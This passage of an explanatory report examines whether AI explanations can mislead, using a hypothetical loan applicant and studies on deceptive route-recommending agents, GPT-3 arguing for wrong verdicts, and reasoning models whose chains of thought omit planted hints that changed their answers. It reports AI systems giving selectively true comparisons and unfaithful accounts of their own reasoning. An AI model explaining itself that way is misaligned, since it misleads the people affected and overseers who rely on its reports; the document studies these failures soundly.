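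Participants saw a map with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and participants chose again. The researchers had in mind a shop owner who pays to have drivers sent past the shop. They wrote the explanations for the recommendations themselves, in four styles, and later tested a fifth agent that gave no explicit explanation.

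| Agent | What it gave people | How often they changed route |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, truthful, general remarks about traffic and distance | Over 43% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with even slower routes only | Over 43% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's good taste | 18% |
| Statistical | Formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Plain | A table ranking the routes by speed | 10.7% |

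Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. When they could afterwards choose an agent to install in their own car, 78% picked the exhaustive or the contrastive one, the two that had misled people most.

The contrastive agent used the same trick as the lender did when it compared Ana with her neighbour. Every comparison the agent made was true, but it left out the routes that would have made its recommendation look bad. Participants could have caught the omission because the travel times were on the map, whereas Ana has no similar information to check the lender's comparison against.

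Some participants may have thought the agent knew something about the traffic that the map didn't show, and nobody lost any real time by taking the longer route. The plain agent also differed from the others in several ways, so it is unclear which difference protected people. Some people still followed the plain agent's false recommendation.

### False explanations of news headlines

Language models can produce persuasive reasons for almost any claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied this with 589 Americans. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could then revise the rating. The statements were news headlines for some people and trivia for others. Some people also saw an explanation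 of the verdict.

The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3, an early large language model, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because". For the deceptive explanations, they made it argue for the wrong verdict. These were arguments about the headlines, not accounts of how GPT-3 reached a verdict, so they differ from an explanation of Ana's score. They are still relevant to her case because a lender could give her an equally fluent false reason.

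Wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This finding deserves less weight because they hadn't planned the comparison. The difference may arise simply because someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further when an honest explanation confirms it, while a deceptive explanation can move that person a long way.

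Few personal qualities protected people from deceptive explanations. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to them, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when the reasons didn't support the verdict, but the effect wasn't significant for true headlines.

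Danry and colleagues therefore suggest teaching people to recognise bad arguments. This might help with a badly argued falsehood, but it wouldn't help Ana with her neighbour's figures. They contain no error of logic, so she would have to notice that a comparison is missing.

In an earlier experiment, *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) altered explanations of a text classifier's outputs and showed them to 200 participants. The altered explanations fooled people, but machine-learning methods could detect even alterations that seemed minor. These methods require some knowledge of the model or the subject, which a regulator could demand but an applicant usually doesn't have.

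### Stating what a comparison can't show

An honest lender could fix Eva's letter by adding one sentence about the comparison with the neighbour: "We compared you with someone in your postcode, so these figures can't show whether your postcode affected our decision."

A dishonest lender wouldn't add the sentence voluntarily. A rule requiring it would still help, because anyone could then spot a breach by reading the letter, without having to prove what Finn intended. The rule should require only the few limits that matter to the applicant, because two pages of caveats might make the letter more impressive, as the trust-junk experiment suggests.

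In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) discuss explanations that people and AI systems develop together. They see some promise in skilful users with a "healthy distrust". Distrust could lead Ana to ask another question, but she wouldn't learn from distrust alone that her postcode had lost her ten points.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

If the lender has to choose its comparison before it sees any applications, Finn can't search for a convenient one. Hinns and colleagues recommend this kind of rule for counterfactuals. They say providers should publish their settings, their random seeds and how much searching they did, and that a policy should set the seeds so that providers can't pick them. They also want whole sectors, such as banking, to agree on shared models, methods and measures of quality.

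The choice still matters even if someone makes it early. A lender that decided years ago to compare every applicant with a neighbour would never reveal the effect of a postcode, even if it followed its rule perfectly. A regulator, or at least someone other than the lender, should therefore choose the rule. For Ana, a good rule might require the smallest sufficient change in each feature separately, including features she can't easily change. Her letter would then list an income of 37, a debt of 5 and an unflagged postcode. A model with hundreds of inputs would need another rule for which ones to list.

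A fixed comparison also conflicts with the pragmatic view, because it may not answer the question Ana asked. The lender could combine the two by sending everyone the standard explanation and letting Ana request another comparison, such as one with Ben. Ana would choose the second comparison, so the lender couldn't use it to hide anything.

### Letting outsiders test the model

Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing explanations is worthwhile. An examiner without access to the model can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. Checking more than that requires enough access to test the decisions directly, which would make the explanations unnecessary.

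Ana's case supports much of this. An examiner with access to the lender's model could take a thousand applications from flagged postcodes, remove the flag and run them again. Every score would rise by ten points. The examiner would discover the postcode's effect without reading any of the letters, and could count how many people were refused a loan because of it.

This also makes it less worrying that cherry-picking is hard to detect. To prove that a lender deliberately withheld a counterfactual, a regulator would have to know everything the lender tried, but a single run of the model can show that the lender's letter left out something decisive. Regulators would therefore do better to prohibit misleading explanations whatever the intent, and to consider intent when they set the penalty.

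Explanations alone aren't a substitute for access to the model. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods can't certify that a model treats groups fairly, so an auditor who saw only SHAP values or counterfactuals could approve a discriminatory model. Access to the model has a weakness too, because a lender might give the auditor a different version from the one it uses.

Bordt and colleagues add that an organisation with a black box will always keep some discretion. Where society won't allow any, they think the only solution is to forbid black boxes and require readable or otherwise constrained models. That would make concealment harder but wouldn't end selective explanation. Ana's lender uses a readable rule with only four terms, and both of its misleading letters follow correctly from it. To prevent such letters, the lender would have to publish the rule or let someone else decide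 what the letters must contain.

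## Do language models explain their own answers?

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its scoring rule with a language model. The model reads her application, writes "refuse", and can then write the letter giving the reasons, so the lender no longer needs a separate method such as LIME or SHAP to produce them.

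The lender can ask the model why it gave an answer, which produces a self-explanation, or have it write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some recent models always write a long "thinking" text before giving a short visible answer.

A model writes a self-explanation after it has made the decision, so the explanation can't affect the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates the explanation the way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it produced the answer. The letter might therefore contain whatever loan officers usually write about applicants like Ana.

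The model generates its answer from both the prompt, which contains Ana's application, and its own written reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes answers that the model reaches through its written reasoning from answers that it takes directly from the prompt. When the answer comes directly from the prompt, the reasoning may look sensible but have had no effect.

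### How a model added 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Researchers traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the total was roughly 92, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together, these results gave the answer, 95.

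When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

Other explanations matched the model's internal computation more closely. When the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. But when it had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

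These are a few examples from one model. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model may have done a calculation that the method doesn't show. It also takes a person a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application could be much longer.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

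In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Pairs such as "ocean–moon", meant to prompt the answer "Tide", raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent."

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, students who read a passage from a novel said that certain descriptions had increased its emotional impact, although removing those descriptions made no measurable difference. Other students, who hadn't read the descriptions, predicted almost exactly the same effects. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

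The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the students may have been right that something else mattered more than the word pair. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

Psychologists call a sincere but false account of this kind a confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may produce something with the same structure. The comparison requires only that a plausible account can come from a different process than the behaviour it describes, not that a model believes anything. People can confabulate too, so Ana couldn't rely completely on a human loan officer's reasons either.

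### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer without looking inside the model. They add a hint that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Suppose a tester takes 100 applications that the lender's language model approved, adds the line "The branch manager would refuse this one" to each, and runs them again. The model now refuses 40 of them.

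| | Account mentions the manager | Account doesn't mention the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 10 | 30 |
| Decision stayed the same | 6 | 54 |

The usual measure is the share of changed decisions in which the explanation mentions the hint, here 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. In the other 30 cases, the applicant would read an explanation that cites income or debt and doesn't mention the manager.

This measure ignores the bottom row. If every account mentioned the manager, the model would score 100%, but applicants still couldn't tell whether the manager's opinion had mattered to them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore use the correlation between a factor's changing the answer and the account's mentioning it. A correlation of 1 means that accounts mention the factor exactly when it changes the answer. For the table,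 it is

(10 × 54 − 30 × 6) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 16 × 84) ≈ 0.20

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think many tests overlook this. If five of the 100 approvals turned into refusals when the tester repeated the first run, then about five of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager, and the disclosure rate would be closer to 10 in 35, or 29%. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar correction by subtracting the students who would have named Tide anyway.

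### How often models disclose hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that text suggesting a particular answer could change a model's answer without being mentioned in the model's written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes this as the basic demonstration for modern language models.

Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, using models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later papers summarise the results differently. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases, while Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. On either summary, the reasoning often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

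Young tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can run, including DeepSeek-R1. The hints included a professor's opinion and a supposedly leaked answer. Young then searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
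| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with such words only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of responses mentioned this in both the thinking text and the answer, perhaps because an expert's opinion is a respectable reason to give.

These figures are rough because a keyword can appear without an admission that the hint mattered, and an admission can use other words. Some of the wrong answers may also have been unrelated to the hint. But the gap between the two texts is large, and it matters to Ana because a lender would probably send her only the visible answer.

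Asking a model why it gave an answer may not reveal the reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a reason for leaving something off a list into a model's written reasoning, which reliably changed the list. When the researchers then asked why the item was missing, 30,000 times in all, the model usually did not give the inserted reason.

### Changing the written reasoning

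Another test checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The tester cuts the reasoning short, puts a mistake in it or replaces it with dots, and sees whether the answer changes. For example, the lender's model might write that Ana owes 12 thousand, too much for her income. The tester could change the 12 to a 2 and let the model continue. If the model still refuses her, that step probably didn't determine the decision.

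This test and the hint test measure different things. Ana's refusal could depend on the sentence about her debt even if the manager's note also influenced it. The refusal could also stay the same after the change because the model disregarded the 2 as inconsistent with her application.

Written reasoning seems to affect a model's answer more when the model needs it to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports earlier findings that answers depended more on the written steps when problems required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended not to rely on their steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A long chain of thought about an easy loan application may therefore have little effect on the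 decision.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's reasoning when it gave opposite answers to the same question. The steps stayed very similar, and only the reason given at the end changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If similar steps can precede both "approve" and "refuse", Ana can't tell from reading them what decided her case.

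### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network performs a huge number of operations at once, so any description of them in a few sentences must leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may still report other factors that contributed to the answer.

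Researchers gave three fairly small models questions with planted hints. A test based on those hints classified at least 80% of the models' reasoning as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their experiments, and 60% of the time in one. So some of the reasoning that failed the hint test did affect the answer.

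They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The manager's note might lead the lender's model to write more about Ana's debt, and those sentences might then lead it to refuse her application. Her debt would have contributed to the refusal, but it wouldn't have caused one without the note.

Their third argument is weaker. They generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for one model, though below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

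1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

A model could reach that figure even if it left out the hint 87% of the time, and Ana gets only one letter, not 16. For the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of an account false, but the omission can matter as much as a falsehood. If the manager's opinion turned an approval into a refusal, an account that mentions only debt leaves out what Ana would most need to know to contest the decision.

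### Predicting what the model will do next

A more favourable test asks whether an account helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted how the tested model would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

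gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with measured gains from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between people's reports and outsiders' guesses, except that here the substitutes did slightly worse. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information that another model's lacks, but not much, because the substitutes still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

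Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The predictors were also language models, which may use explanations differently from how people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

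Mayne and colleagues prefer prediction tests to hint tests partly because they think newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves little to measure. That isn't yet true of all models, since those Young tested gave the hinted wrong answer in almost a third of about 35,000 responses. A weakness of prediction tests is that a false explanation can still predict every decision, as the one about renting did.

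### Training models to describe themselves

If models learn their explanations from human writing, training them on facts about their own behaviour might improve those explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to report these results.

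On new questions, the untrained model correctly described the effect of removing the hint 8.9% of the time, and the trained copy did so 83.4% of the time. A different model given the same training to describe Qwen3-8B was correct 58.1% of the time. This suggests that a model has an advantage in describing itself, although the trained copy was describing the original model rather than itself.

A model may be able to identify what influenced its answer and still not mention it in its explanation. Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still often left the phrase out.

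The researchers then rewarded models for mentioning a phrase only when it had changed the answer. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted credit, the explanation should mention that word; otherwise it shouldn't. The correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on types of question the models hadn't been trained on.

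However, training on one kind of insertion helped little with another. Models that had learned to mention random words still mostly didn't mention a user's stated opinion. A lender that trained its model to disclose the manager's notes couldn't assume the model would also disclose the effect of a postcode.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to general descriptions, training models to describe how they handle a type of request in a way that predicts what they do. Li and colleagues point out that training could also change the behaviour to fit the description. If the lender's model wrote that it ignores postcodes, the lender could train it until that was true, which Ana might prefer to being told accurately that it uses them.

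### Rationalization or justification

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* argues that a chain of thought is text the model generates after, alongside or only partly through the computation behind its answer, and that this text is not the model's own reasoning. On this view, an account that fits the answer but not the computation is a rationalization.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who complain that language models can't explain themselves are wrong to demand a trace of the mechanism, which people can't give for their own brains either. A model can still give reasons that, if true, make sense of its answer.

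Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is false as an account of how it got 95, but the method does prove that 95 is correct, and anyone can check it. The false account does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor, who can judge the evidence without knowing how the model selected it. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are consistent if acting on an explanation means relying on what it reports about the model. The doctor relies on the medical evidence, whereas an engineer correcting the model needs to know what evidence it used.

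Ana's position is closer to the engineer's. "A debt of 12 is too high for an income of 30" may be a reasonable argument for refusing her, and one she could dispute. But if the manager's note caused the refusal, she could pay off the debt and still be refused.

The lender can test whether the note affected the decision by running her application with and without it, repeating each version because the model's answers vary. If the model refuses her in 18 of 20 runs with the note and only 3 of 20 without it, the note had a large effect, even if every letter mentions only her debt.
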